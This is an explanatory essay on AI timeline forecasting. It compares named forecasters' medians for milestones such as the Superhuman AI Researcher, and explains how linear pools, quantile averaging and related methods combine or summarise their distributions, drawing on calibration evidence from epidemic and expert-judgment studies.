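Two forecasts can pass most of these checks and still be far apart. *Timelines Forecast* put the same question, with the same conditions, to several forecasters in early 2025. Dan Schwarz of the forecasting company FutureSearch recorded that, for the superhuman coder, Nikola Jurkovic's median was 2028, Lifland's was 2030 and FutureSearch's was 2033.

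### Kokotajlo and Lifland in April 2026

On 2 April 2026, Kokotajlo published a median of mid-2028 for AC and Lifland published a median of mid-2030. Both seem to be final forecasts, since the AI Futures Project presented them as revisions of earlier final forecasts. It is less clear whether both forecasters made the same assumption about slowdowns, because the group had not yet settled on one and has not said what each of them assumed. Different assumptions could explain some of the two-year gap.

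The rest should come from the inputs and the adjustments. Two differences in the inputs are public. Kokotajlo thought AI's time horizon was doubling every 4 months, and Lifland thought every 4.5. Kokotajlo also required a horizon of one year of work for an AC. He had just lowered his requirement to that level because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland had required over a century, and the April update doesn't mention a change.

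A rough calculation shows how much these inputs matter. Suppose that the horizon starts at two hours, that a working year has 2,000 hours, and that Lifland still required 100 years. The waits are then:

| Inputs | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: 4 months, one year of work | 40 months | 26 months |
| 4.5 months, one year of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| Lifland: 4.5 months, 100 years of work | 75 months | 37 months |

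The difference in doubling times, which the April update reports most prominently, accounts for only three to five months. The required horizon matters more, though how much more depends on the shape of the trend. Both forecasters mostly expect the trend to accelerate, so their views are closer to the right-hand column, in which the two inputs together account for about 11 months. This calculation leaves out the rest of the full model, but the result is similar to the one-year gap between their model outputs in December, when both used a doubling time of 5.5 months.

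That leaves about a year unexplained. The obvious candidate is Lifland's allowance for errors in the model and for shortages of data, which had added about a year and a half to his median in December. If he kept all of it in April, it would more than account for the remaining year. But the group did not say how much of his mid-2030 date came from this adjustment rather than the model, so the division between inputs and adjustment is a guess. A reader commenting on the April update rightly asked whether the gap came down to a few key disagreements, and how large they were.

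Some of the difference may be impossible to trace from published material. In December, Kokotajlo wrote that he had private information that pushed him towards somewhat earlier dates. He also gave some weight to an intuition that AC could not be more than five years away, given how far AI had come in the previous five, because such intuitions had served him well over the past decade. Lifland drew a different lesson from his own record, because making his AI 2027 forecast later than the model's had turned out to be a good idea. Both were drawing reasonably on experience, and they could agree on a doubling time without settling whose experience is the better guide.

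The August forecasts are some evidence that the time-horizon inputs were never the main cause of the disagreement. By then both men gave most weight to the coding speed-up, which doesn't require deciding whether an AC needs a horizon of a year or a century. If that question had been the main cause, the two forecasts should have moved closer together, but their final medians were slightly further apart than in April.

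### Greenblatt's position between them

A third forecaster can be close to one of these two on coding but differ from both on later milestones. Greenblatt published his medians in spring 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. His main milestone was "AI R&D parity", when the leading AI company would be better off firing everyone who works on AI research than going back to the AI of 2020. This is related to the SAR but somewhat easier to reach, because it compares the AI with the company's actual staff rather than the world's best researchers. His median for this milestone was early 2031, while Ajeya Cotra, whose definition he used, had a median of early 2030.

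Greenblatt first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, closer to Kokotajlo on coding and closer to Lifland on superintelligence. After working through his numbers more carefully, he decided he was close to Lifland on both AC and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), but with an earlier date for AC and a later one for TED-AI. His TED-AI median was about three and a half years after his parity median, so around mid-2034, compared with about mid-2033 for Lifland and mid-2029 for Kokotajlo. Greenblatt therefore falls between the other two on coding but has the latest median of the three on TED-AI.

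Even here the milestones may differ. Greenblatt worried that the AI Futures Project's test for TED-AI was weaker than the group intended, so he added a requirement that the AI beat human experts in any reasonably important research field where the work can be done remotely. This stricter definition could explain part of the one-year gap between his median and Lifland's. He also warned that his views were unstable and had shifted moderately in the week before he published, so a difference of a few months between his median and anyone else's probably means very little.

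The dates also don't show how fast he expects AI to improve after parity. His medians for parity and TED-AI are three and a half years apart, but he put the median time between the two events at about 1.75 years, assuming parity comes before 2035. As with Lifland's forecasts, the long tails make the later median even later. Asking two forecasters for the waiting time itself is a better way to find out whether they disagree about this stage.

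In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt named his two biggest disagreements with Kokotajlo. The first was about how fast time horizons would grow. Greenblatt expected them to double about every 170 days. Kokotajlo gave roughly a 35% chance that accelerating growth would make the doublings twice as fast on average until AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability, while Greenblatt gave this 10% or 15%. The second was about how long it would take to go from such tasks to the full automation of research engineering. Greenblatt's median was about two years, and Kokotajlo expected a smaller gap.

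Knowing these specific disagreements is much more informative than knowing the two medians, because events can provide evidence about each one separately. By spring 2026, Greenblatt thought that growth had clearly begun to accelerate on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, and that this had started somewhat earlier than his median. He moved his forecasts earlier partly for this reason. He still thought that AI's poor judgment was a serious weakness and that judgment was improving more slowly than other abilities, which bears more on his second disagreement with Kokotajlo.

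The same checks apply to his own revisions. In 2025 he gave a 15% chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029. In 2026 he described his new figure as a bit below 30%, almost double. But he gave 30% for parity and perhaps 26% for full automation, meaning that firing all the humans would slow progress by only about 5%. His estimate for the original milestone therefore rose from 15% to perhaps 26%, which is still a large increase.

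### How much A and B overlap

If A and B still disagree after going through all five questions, their disagreement is smaller than medians of 2028 and 2030 make it sound. B gives a 24% chance that the SAR will have arrived by A's median, and A gives a 24% chance that it will not have arrived by B's median.

Drawing both density curves on one chart gives a fuller measure. The area that lies under both of them is the probability the two forecasts share. For two lognormal distributions with the same sigma and with median waits m₁ and m₂, where m₂ is the longer:

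overlap = 2 × Φ(−ln(m₂/m₁) / (2σ))

A's and B's forecasts overlap by 73%, so moving only 27% of the probability to other dates would turn A's forecast into B's. Their probabilities for any single deadline can therefore differ by at most 27 percentage points. They differ most for early June 2029, by which time A gives the SAR nearly a 64% chance of having arrived and B gives it just over 36%.

The formula contains the ratio of the waits, not the number of years between them, and the spread matters as much as the ratio:

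| Median waits | Sigma | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 and 4.5 years (A and B) | 1.0 | 73% |
| 2.25 and 4.5 years | 0.5 | 49% |
| 20 and 22.25 years | 1.0 | 96% |
| 4 and 13 years | 1.0 | 56% |
| 4 and 40 years | 1.0 | 25% |

If A and B were more confident, with a sigma of 0.5, the same two medians would represent a much more serious disagreement. A gap of two and a quarter years would be minor if both expected the SAR about twenty years from now.

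The ratio is a limited guide to what people should do. In August 2026 a reader pointed out that the ratio between the times left until Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had been growing, even though the event was getting closer. Lifland replied that if one median were a day away and the other ten days away, the two forecasts would have much the same practical implications. He didn't want to use the plain difference either, because a one-year gap is a bigger disagreement when the medians are half a year and a year and a half away than when they are a decade away. He thought the right measure was somewhere between the ratio and the difference, and agreed it was somewhat concerning that the gap hadn't shrunk.

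Looking for overlap also helps when one forecaster seems to say yes and the other no. A week after Lifland and colleagues forecast in November 2026 that a SAR would likely arrive in 2027, Mowshowitz put the chance under 50%, "but not so far under". Both forecasts were about the same milestone and year, under similar conditions. If the probabilities were, say, 60% and 40%, one side would expect a SAR in 2027 and the other wouldn't, but neither could sensibly ignore the other outcome.

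### Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil in 2023

The best-known comparison of this kind began with much larger differences. In November 2023 Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI spent three hours in a written discussion of why their forecasts disagreed. All three estimated, on the same day, when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people now do fully remotely. *AI Timelines*, by Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives the median waits as 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. In a later conversation published by Epoch AI, Erdil described the three of them as separated by factors of about three.

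Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from models that ask how much computing power AGI would need and when the world will have it. Kokotajlo thought they differed because he expected AGI to need far less computing power. He put less weight on comparisons with the human brain, and he thought AI could learn mainly from short tasks, with a small amount of training on long ones. Cotra replied that she now more or less agreed with him on both points. She thought the remaining difference had more to do with how badly AI learned from the examples in front of it, how easily people could trick it, and how long it takes to make anything work in the real world, where she had pictured the products of 2023 arriving in 2021.

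Kokotajlo accepted that he had underestimated these practical delays, but thought they added only a few years. He also thought AI would probably transform the world before AI companies became unable to grow quickly by buying more of the available chips, while Cotra thought it would probably take longer. The moderator, Oliver Habryka, judged that all this explained some of the gap between them but probably not most of it.

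Erdil's disagreement came instead from doubt about this sort of model. He said that if he fully accepted it, he would end up agreeing with Cotra about remote jobs, but he gave only a 50% chance that it captured all or most of what mattered. If it didn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

Doubt of this sort can move a median a long way. Suppose Cotra's distribution is lognormal with a sigma of 1.0 and gives an 87% probability within 40 years. Erdil gives the model a 50% chance of being right. For his overall median to be 40 years, he must assign only a 13% probability within 40 years if the model is wrong, which would put the median for that case about 123 years away. If he raised his trust in the model to 80% and changed nothing else, his overall median would fall from 40 years to less than 18. Lifland's allowance for unknown errors works in the same way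 on a smaller scale. In both cases, the forecasters could agree about every input and still give different dates.

Ord, writing for Forethought, notes that the three curves have the same general shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlap a lot even though their medians differ. The table above gives a rough estimate of the overlap. If all three curves had A's sigma, Kokotajlo's and Cotra's would share 56% of their probability, and Kokotajlo's and Erdil's, whose medians differ tenfold, would share a quarter.

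Since then, as Ord points out, Kokotajlo has moved to later dates and Erdil to earlier ones. Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work moved from about 2063, the date implied by his 2023 answer, to 2045. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to December 2030, the date he gave in January 2026 for TED-AI. These milestones are not quite the same as the one in the 2023 question, so the exact size of each move is uncertain, but the gap had shrunk from about 36 years to about 14. By November 2026, Kokotajlo had moved back close to his 2023 forecast.

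## Combining two distributions into one

Suppose A and B have checked that they are forecasting the same thing and still disagree. A company that wants a safety plan ready by the end of 2027 needs a single probability that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive by then, so it has to combine the two distributions. The different ways of combining them give similar answers when forecasters are as uncertain as A and B, but if both forecasters are confident, one method can give a probability twenty times as high as another.

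### Five ways to average

Both cumulative curves can be plotted on one chart, with dates along the bottom and probability up the side. One way to combine them is the linear pool, which averages the curves vertically by taking the mean of the two probabilities at each date. Another is quantile averaging, which averages them horizontally by taking the mean of the two dates at each probability.

Write A(t) and B(t) for the two forecasters' chances of arrival within t years, a(t) and b(t) for the heights of their density curves, and A⁻¹(p) and B⁻¹(p) for the waits at which their cumulative curves reach probability p. If A gets weight w and B gets the rest, the main methods are:

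- linear pool: chance within t years = w × A(t) + (1 − w) × B(t)
- quantile averaging in years: wait at p = w × A⁻¹(p) + (1 − w) × B⁻¹(p)
- quantile averaging in log-years: wait at p = A⁻¹(p)^w × B⁻¹(p)^(1 − w)
- logarithmic pool: density at t = a(t)^w × b(t)^(1 − w) / c, where c makes the total area 1
- geometric mean of odds: odds of arrival within t years = (A(t) / (1 − A(t)))^w × (B(t) / (1 − B(t)))^(1 − w)

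With equal weights, w is one half. By the end of 2027, A gives the SAR a 40% chance and B gives it 17%, so the linear pool gives 29%. In odds, A's 40% is 0.67 to 1 and B's 17% is 0.21 to 1. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.37 to 1, which is a probability of 27%.

Quantile averaging starts from the dates instead. The median waits of 2.25 and 4.5 years average to 3.4 years, and the 90th percentiles of 8.1 and 16.2 years average to 12.2. Averaging in log-years means multiplying the two waits and taking the square root, which gives a median of 3.2 years. Counting from 1 April 2026, the results are:

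| Method | Median | 80% interval, in years | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | June 2029 | 0.8 to 12.4 | 29% | 65% |
| Quantile averaging in years | August 2029 | 0.9 to 12.2 | 26% | 63% |
| Quantile averaging in log-years | June 2029 | 0.9 to 11.5 | 27% | 66% |
| Logarithmic pool | June 2029 | 0.9 to 11.5 | 27% | 66% |
| Geometric mean of odds | June 2029 | 0.9 to 11.3 | 27% | 66% |

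The third and fourth rows are identical because these two methods coincide when both forecasters use lognormal curves with the same sigma.

The methods give medians within about ten weeks of each other, and their probabilities for either deadline differ by at most three or four percentage points. The results are this close because A and B disagree little compared with how uncertain each of them is. The linear pool's variance equals the average of the forecasters' own variances plus the variance of their means (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026, *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health*). On the log scale, A and B each have a variance of 1. Their means are 0.69 apart, so each is 0.35 from the midpoint, and their disagreement adds 0.35², or 0.12, which is only about 11% of the total. The rest is uncertainty that A and B each had already, and every method keeps it.

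### When the forecasters are confident

If A and B keep the same medians but each has a sigma of 0.25, A's 80% interval shrinks to 1.6 to 3.1 years and B's to 3.3 to 6.2, so the intervals no longer overlap. Disagreement now accounts for 66% of the variance, and the choice of method matters a great deal.

| Method | 80% interval, in years | By end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 1.8 to 5.6 | 8% |
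| Quantile averaging in years | 2.4 to 4.6 | 0.4% |
| Quantile averaging in log-years, or logarithmic pool | 2.3 to 4.4 | 0.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.4 to 4.1 | 0.4% |

The linear pool now has two peaks, a tall one in spring 2028 and a low one in spring 2030 that barely rises above the dip between them. Quantile averaging gives a single peak between the two forecasters' own. Averaging dates in this way can give a high probability to a period that neither forecaster is confident about. Here it puts 80% of the probability between 2.4 and 4.6 years, while A gives that period only 36% and B gives it 54%.

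A gives a 16% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027, and B gives almost none. The linear pool gives about 8%, while the other methods give close to zero. A company that used quantile averaging would conclude that it could safely ignore the possibility of a SAR by then, even though one of its two advisers had put the chance at 16%.

### What each method keeps and loses

The linear pool treats the two forecasts as competing accounts of the future and each weight as the probability that its account is right, so disagreement makes the combined distribution wider. Quantile averaging treats them as two imperfect estimates of the same underlying distribution, so it averages the disagreement away and gives a result about as wide as a typical single forecast. When nobody can yet check the forecasts against events, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) recommend choosing the method whose assumption fits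 better, in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*.

In their simulated epidemics, four models predicted how many people would catch a disease in a year. In one version, two models assumed that immunity fades and two that it lasts. Quantile averaging predicted a number of cases in between, which was unlikely under either assumption, and the linear pool scored better on 84% of the simulated outcomes. The models also predicted the size of the largest weekly peak, which fading immunity hardly affected. For the peak, quantile averaging scored better 71% of the time when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates.

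AI forecasters disagree in both ways. Estimates that the AI time horizon doubles every 4 months or every 4.5 differ as two noisy readings of the same data might, so it is sensible to average them. The dispute over whether the trend accelerates towards infinity or continues as a steady exponential is more like the question about immunity, and so is Ege Erdil's doubt about whether models based on computing power capture most of what matters. If either side of such a dispute is right, the answer probably isn't halfway between them.

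Quantile averaging also gives different results in years and in log-years. For A and B, the two combined medians are only ten weeks apart, but the gap can be much larger in the tail. The AI Futures Project's three forecasts for an Automated Coder (AC), made in August 2026, had 90th percentiles of April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. Averaging the waits in years gives a combined 90th percentile in 2050, and averaging them in log-years gives one in 2042, though the combined median is in late 2028 either way. No scale is neutral. Someone who thinks in multiples of the wait will prefer log-years, and someone who plans by the calendar will prefer years. The linear pool avoids this problem because it doesn't average dates.

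Probability assigned to "never" also causes problems. If B gives "never" 10% and A gives it 0%, the linear pool gives it 5% and still has a 90th percentile. Quantile averaging can't produce a 90th percentile, because B doesn't have one.

The logarithmic pool gives more weight to the more confident forecaster. If A's sigma is 0.5 and B's is 1.5, quantile averaging in log-years still gives a median of 3.2 years, but the logarithmic pool gives 2.4 years because it effectively gives A 90% of the weight. This is desirable only if A's confidence is justified.

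The logarithmic pool has the attractive property of being externally Bayesian. If both forecasters agree on how to interpret new evidence, updating their forecasts and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. The linear pool lacks this property. If no SAR has arrived by the end of 2027, updating the existing linear pool shifts its weights to 42% A and 58% B, because B thought this outcome more likely. Updating the two forecasts separately and then pooling them again would restore equal weights.

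People often combine single probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds, but *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the plain average instead. In its example, two experts give an event 10% and 1%. The geometric mean of their odds gives about 3.2%, and the plain average gives 5.5%. The gap widens as the lower estimate falls. If the second expert says one in a million, the plain average is still 5%, but the geometric mean is about 0.03%. Anyone willing to give an extremely low number can therefore overrule everyone else. People who call something nearly impossible often don't have strong evidence and are just neglecting the chance that their reasoning is wrong, so they shouldn't have this much influence.

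Pooling odds can also give inconsistent probabilities for dates. Pooling A's and B's odds separately for three periods (up to the end of 2027, 2028 to 2030, and after 2030) gives 27%, 36% and 34%, which add up to only 97%. The answer depends on which probabilities the forecaster chooses to pool. As Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) point out in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, a linear formula stays the same whether one applies it to cumulative curves, densities or the probabilities of single events, but nonlinear formulas don't.

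### Is the linear pool too wide?

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, their 80% intervals contain the truth 80% of the time. Gneiting and Ranjan proved that the linear pool of two calibrated forecasters who sometimes disagree is too wide.

If a forecaster is calibrated, the heights of their cumulative curves at the dates when past events happened spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many events. The pool's height at each date is the average of the two forecasters' heights, and averages cluster towards the middle. Events therefore fall near the centre of the pooled distribution more often than that distribution implies.

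This argument against the linear pool assumes that forecasters are calibrated, but experts' intervals are usually too narrow. In that case the pool's extra width helps, and Gneiting and Ranjan think this partly explains why the pool has done so well in practice.

The best evidence on human experts comes from *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022). Cooke used 49 studies in which 530 experts gave ranges for quantities in their own fields, including 580 whose true values the researchers already knew. He tested whether those true values were compatible with the stated ranges, and only 140 of the experts, or 26%, passed at the usual 5% level. Quantile averaging was more precise than an equally weighted linear pool, but it failed the test in 28 of the 49 studies, while the linear pool failed in only 2.

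*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) found that averaging quantiles did better than averaging probabilities (the linear pool) on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. This held both when the linear pool was too wide and when it was too narrow.

Epidemic forecasts suggest that the answer depends on how unusual the period is. Shandross and colleagues combined forecasts of weekly flu admissions to American hospitals from 42 models over two seasons. They compared each combination with a naive baseline, using a score that penalizes both wide intervals and misses:

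| Combination | Improvement on baseline | 50% intervals that held the truth | 95% intervals that held the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 27% | 57% | 96% |
| Median of the quantiles | 20% | 48% | 81% |
| Mean of the quantiles | 16% | 46% | 78% |

The linear pool's 50% intervals were too wide, as the theorem predicts. Its 95% intervals were about right, while those of the other methods were far too narrow. Much of the linear pool's advantage came from the second season, which had an unusually early and large peak. The quantile methods were more reliable in the milder season.

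Forecasts for several months ahead are more like forecasts of AI dates, and there too a linear pool did better. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, evaluated projections from up to nine teams at a time. For weekly cases, a typical single model's 95% intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. A linear pool that dropped the highest and lowest values before averaging raised this to 79%, and it performed better than both the ordinary linear pool and a form of quantile averaging. Its intervals were still too narrow, though, and pooling can't add a possibility that every team has overlooked.

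None of these tests involved the date of an unprecedented technology. The closest in form is *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues, 2025), which predicted the first hard freeze of winter in Scandinavia and, like A and B, used lognormal curves for the waiting time. In its simulations, the linear pool was too wide even when neither source was biased. But the simulated sources were calibrated by design, and nobody has shown that any forecaster of AI is calibrated.

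The linear pool is the better default for AI dates because much of the disagreement is about how AI progress works, experts tend to be overconfident, and failing to anticipate an early arrival could be very harmful. If the forecasters' distributions are already as wide as A's and B's, the extra width has almost no downside.

### Equal weights and track records

So far A and B have had equal weights. Giving A 70% would move the linear pool's median about five months earlier, to the start of 2029, and raise the chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 from 29% to 33%. This change is bigger than most of the differences between methods, so the weights are more worth debating than the choice of method.

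Equal weights are hard to beat. In early 2020, researchers asked human experts about the coming months of the COVID-19 pandemic and pooled their answers with equal weights. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the pool was in the more accurate half of the forecasts on 36 of 44 questions. The pool's advantage is consistency. An individual expert may do better on a given question, but it is hard to know in advance which expert will. However, *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* notes that equal weights count an uninformed or malicious forecaster as much as anyone else.

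Cooke favours weighting experts by performance. Experts answer test questions from their own field, typically about ten, and those whose ranges are both accurate and narrow get more weight. This method had the best combined score for accuracy and precision in 40 of the 49 studies, compared with 5 for equal weights and 4 for quantile averaging. The comparison is biased in its favour, because the same questions were used to set the weights and to evaluate the result. Performance weighting also scored higher on average than equal weighting for both accuracy and precision, but it failed the accuracy test in 3 studies, compared with 2 for equal weighting.

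Someone could try this on AI forecasters by asking them for ranges on next quarter's benchmark scores, revenues and time horizons. This would probably identify the badly overconfident ones, but it is much less clear whether skill at predicting the next quarter carries over to predicting a SAR.

Track records can also mislead when conditions change. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) worked on the U.S. COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined many teams' forecasts for the next four weeks. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, they describe weighting the teams by their accuracy over the previous twelve weeks. This improved the forecasts of deaths, for which a few teams were consistently good, but made the forecasts of cases worse.

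In July 2021, only one model predicted the rapid growth of the Delta wave. It had the best score by a wide margin, so the weighting scheme gave it more influence. When the wave began to subside, the model kept predicting growth, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. Something similar happened with a different model in the Omicron wave. In both cases, the scheme gave the model the most weight just as its advantage disappeared.

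At the end of 2025, weighting by track record would have favoured Eli Lifland over Daniel Kokotajlo, because Lifland's later dates looked more accurate at the time. Less than a year later, AI was speeding up research by more than was likely even under Kokotajlo's model, and the same rule would have favoured Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's forecasts score better when progress is fast and Lifland's when it is slow, so their recent scores mostly reflect how fast recent progress has been.

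Estimating weights statistically takes many past cases, and there are none for the arrival of the first SAR, which will happen only once. Even 20 cases can be too few. Cunen and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 past years of data and with 20. When one source was much better informed than the other and there were only 20 years of data, every method of combining them did worse than using the better source alone. The more elaborate methods, with three numbers to estimate, did worst.

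### Shared evidence and extremising

Weights should also depend on where the forecasters got their information. Suppose a third forecaster, C, runs A's model with nearly the same inputs and gets nearly the same answer. Equal weights would give A's model two-thirds of the total just because two people used it. It would be fairer to give B half and let A and C split the other half.

Deference has the same effect, but it is harder to see. In the earlier example, where B moved from nine years to 4.5 out of deference to A, pooling the published forecasts gives A's judgment about three-quarters of the weight. The pooled median is June 2029. With B's original forecast, it would be late 2030, about 16 months later. B may have been right to defer, but whoever combines the forecasts needs to know that B did.

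When forecasters have separate evidence, an average may instead be too cautious. Suppose A and B both started from a median wait of six years. A learned something that shortened it to 2.25 years, and B learned something unrelated that shortened it to 4.5. A's evidence multiplied the wait by 0.375 and B's by 0.75. Someone with both pieces of evidence would apply both factors and get a median of 1.7 years, or late 2027, which is earlier than either forecaster's. In the simulations by Cunen and colleagues, each source likewise has one of two independent facts about the coming winter.

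The right combined median depends on how much the evidence overlaps. If A and B read the same evidence differently, it is around 3.2 years. If A knows everything B knows and more, it is A's median of 2.25 years. If their evidence is entirely separate, it is 1.7 years. None of the formulas can show which case applies, because they use only the two distributions and not the reasons behind them.

Extremising is meant to correct for this caution by pushing a pooled probability away from 50%, often by raising the odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, the linear pool's probability falls from 29% to 20% for the end of 2027 and rises from 65% to 71% for the end of 2030. Doing this for every date leaves the median unchanged and narrows the 80% interval from 0.8–12.4 years to 1.2–8.1 years.

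The beta-transformed linear pool is a related correction for whole distributions. Ranjan and Gneiting introduced it in 2010, according to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022). It passes the pooled probability through a second curve with two adjustable numbers. When both numbers are 1, the probability stays the same, and when they are equal and above 1, the result is a form of extremising. Choosing these numbers properly again requires past cases. Cunen and colleagues, for example, estimated them for the town of Torsby in Sweden from 19 earlier winters.

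Extremising is a poor fit for AI dates. It narrows the distribution without moving the median, but in the example with separate evidence the median should move by well over a year. It also lowers the forecast probability of an early arrival, which is the outcome people most need to prepare for. The leading forecasters also have little separate evidence, because they look at the same METR time horizons and staff surveys and talk to each other constantly. Unless there is good reason to think that two forecasters know different things, it is safer not to extremise the pooled distribution.

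### Ord's argument for a broad distribution

Most people who follow AI forecasts want to know what to believe when well-informed people disagree, rather than to produce an official combined number. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord argues that if experts keep disagreeing, the right response is a broad distribution.

Ord's main reason is that a narrow distribution requires too much confidence in oneself. Someone who is nearly certain of a date to within a few years must think there is very little chance that a peer who disagrees sees things more clearly. Ord says that among real peers, the other person sees more clearly half the time. The experts also come from different fields and use different evidence and rules of thumb, so no one person is well placed to judge them all. He adds that many of the experts have broad distributions themselves, which makes the range across the whole community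 broader still.

Taken literally, this is an argument for the linear pool. If A thinks B is equally likely to be right, A should give B's distribution a weight of one half. The effect on A's forecast depends on how confident A was. With a sigma of 1.0, A's 80% interval goes from 0.6–8.1 years to 0.8–12.4, a fairly modest change. With a sigma of 0.25, it goes from 1.6–3.1 years to 1.8–5.6, so A is no longer nearly certain about the next few years.

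Ord suggests that people "could do a lot worse" than mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil, whose median waits were 4, 13 and 40 years. If each forecast had a sigma of 1.0, an equal mixture would have a median of about 13 years (2036) and an 80% interval from 2 to 76 years. Quantile averaging in log-years gives almost the same median but a narrower interval, from 3.5 to 46 years. Disagreement between the forecasters accounts for 47% of the mixture's variance, compared with 11% for A and B. Ord's own distribution is similarly wide, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. It is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific progress.

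This is a strong argument against false precision, but it leaves open who counts as a peer. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil met to discuss why they disagreed, so a mixture of their views is wide partly because of how the group was formed. Three people from one office would have given a narrower mixture, and adding a few economists who expect slow progress would have given a wider one. The argument also applies only to disagreement that remains after people have compared definitions and evidence. And a mixture from 2023 can't reflect anything learned since then, including Erdil's shift to a much earlier forecast.

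Some forecasters accept the principle but don't think it changes much. One reader of Ord's essay gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He said that taking other experts into account made his distribution a bit wider and his median later, but also raised his probability for very early dates, so it hardly affected his plans. This fits the figures for A and B, since pooling does little to change a distribution that is already broad.

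### Reasons to keep the forecasts separate

The same reader said that he usually states probabilities close to his own independent view, to avoid what he called deference cascades. If A and B each adopted the pooled distribution and published only that, a newcomer would see two experts agreeing exactly and might take it as strong confirmation. The newcomer couldn't recover the original forecasts or tell that A and B agreed because they had read each other's work. Forecasters who want others to be able to combine their views should publish their independent forecast, and add the one that defers to others if they have one.

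A pooled distribution also hides the reasons for a disagreement. If A expects growth to accelerate and B doesn't, a year of data might show which of them is right, and a reader who has both forecasts will know what to look for. In the confident example, the pool's median is in mid-2029, which is outside both forecasters' 80% intervals. A plan for that date might be too late if A is right and too early if B is.

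Cooke acknowledges that some specialists in expert judgment oppose combining experts' distributions unless a policy decision requires it. According to the medical statistics paper *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, it is sometimes reasonable to give a decision maker each expert's distribution and test how much the decision depends on the choice. But if the forecast feeds into a larger model with many other uncertain inputs, running every combination becomes impractical, and the analyst needs a single distribution. The company with a deadline at the end of 2027 could test its plan against each forecast separately. If the plan is worth having at B's 17%, it is also worth having at A's 40%, so the company doesn't need to combine the two distributions.

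Scenarios are particularly hard to combine. When Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues wrote AI 2027, they used Kokotajlo's timing, although Lifland's median was about three years later. A co-author later explained that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's views, and that giving one person the final say seemed better than deciding by committee. The others found 2027 plausible enough to be happy working on it. That year was Kokotajlo's median when they began. By the time he moved to 2028, the draft was nearly finished and rewriting it would have taken a lot of work.

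A scenario has to describe one sequence of events, and a sequence midway between two people's views might not make sense to either of them. But the group's scenario used one man's early date, and many readers took it for the whole group's prediction. The co-author has since said that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between their views. For its numerical forecasts, the group has mostly avoided this problem by publishing each member's distribution under that member's name. Readers who want a combined figure can calculate one with whatever weights they think are right.

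## Summarising surveys and large panels of forecasters

A group of three forecasters can publish everyone's distribution, but researchers who survey hundreds or thousands of people have to summarise the answers. News reports usually give a single year, called "the experts' median". Researchers calculate that year in two ways, and the results can be years apart.

### Two medians from one panel

Suppose A and B join a panel with three other forecasters. All five forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive, using lognormal curves with a sigma of 1.0. Their median waits from 1 April 2026 are 2.25 years (A), 3 years, 4.5 years (B), 30 years and 60 years.

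The simplest summary is the middle of the five medians, which is B's median of late 2030. The other method averages the five cumulative curves, as in the linear pool, and takes the date at which the pooled curve reaches 50%, which is September 2033. The pooled probability that the SAR has arrived by late 2030 is only 39% because, although A gives 76%, the two forecasters who expect it latest give 3% and less than 1%.

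The median of the medians is the middle forecaster's median, and it doesn't depend on how far away the others are. If the slowest forecaster switched from 60 years to "never", the median of the medians wouldn't change. The pooled median would move by only about eight weeks, but the pooled curve would level off at 80%, so it would no longer have a 90th percentile.

The ranges differ even more than the medians. B's 80% interval runs from 1.2 to 16.2 years, while the pool's runs from 1.1 to 87. Disagreement between forecasters accounts for 63% of the pool's variance on the log scale (compared with 11% for A and B alone), and the forecasters' own uncertainty accounts for the rest. If all five shared B's forecast, a chart of their medians would show a single dot in late 2030, which would look like certainty even though each forecaster would see a 50% chance of a later date.

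### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 predictions of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues.

Two of the milestones sound nearly the same. The first is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the second when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both concern what is feasible, so neither requires companies to replace anyone.

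Each respondent gave three points on a cumulative curve, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The team fitted a gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve with two adjustable parameters, to each respondent's points by minimizing the squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's. They then averaged the fitted cumulative probabilities across respondents for each year. The average reached 50% in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations.

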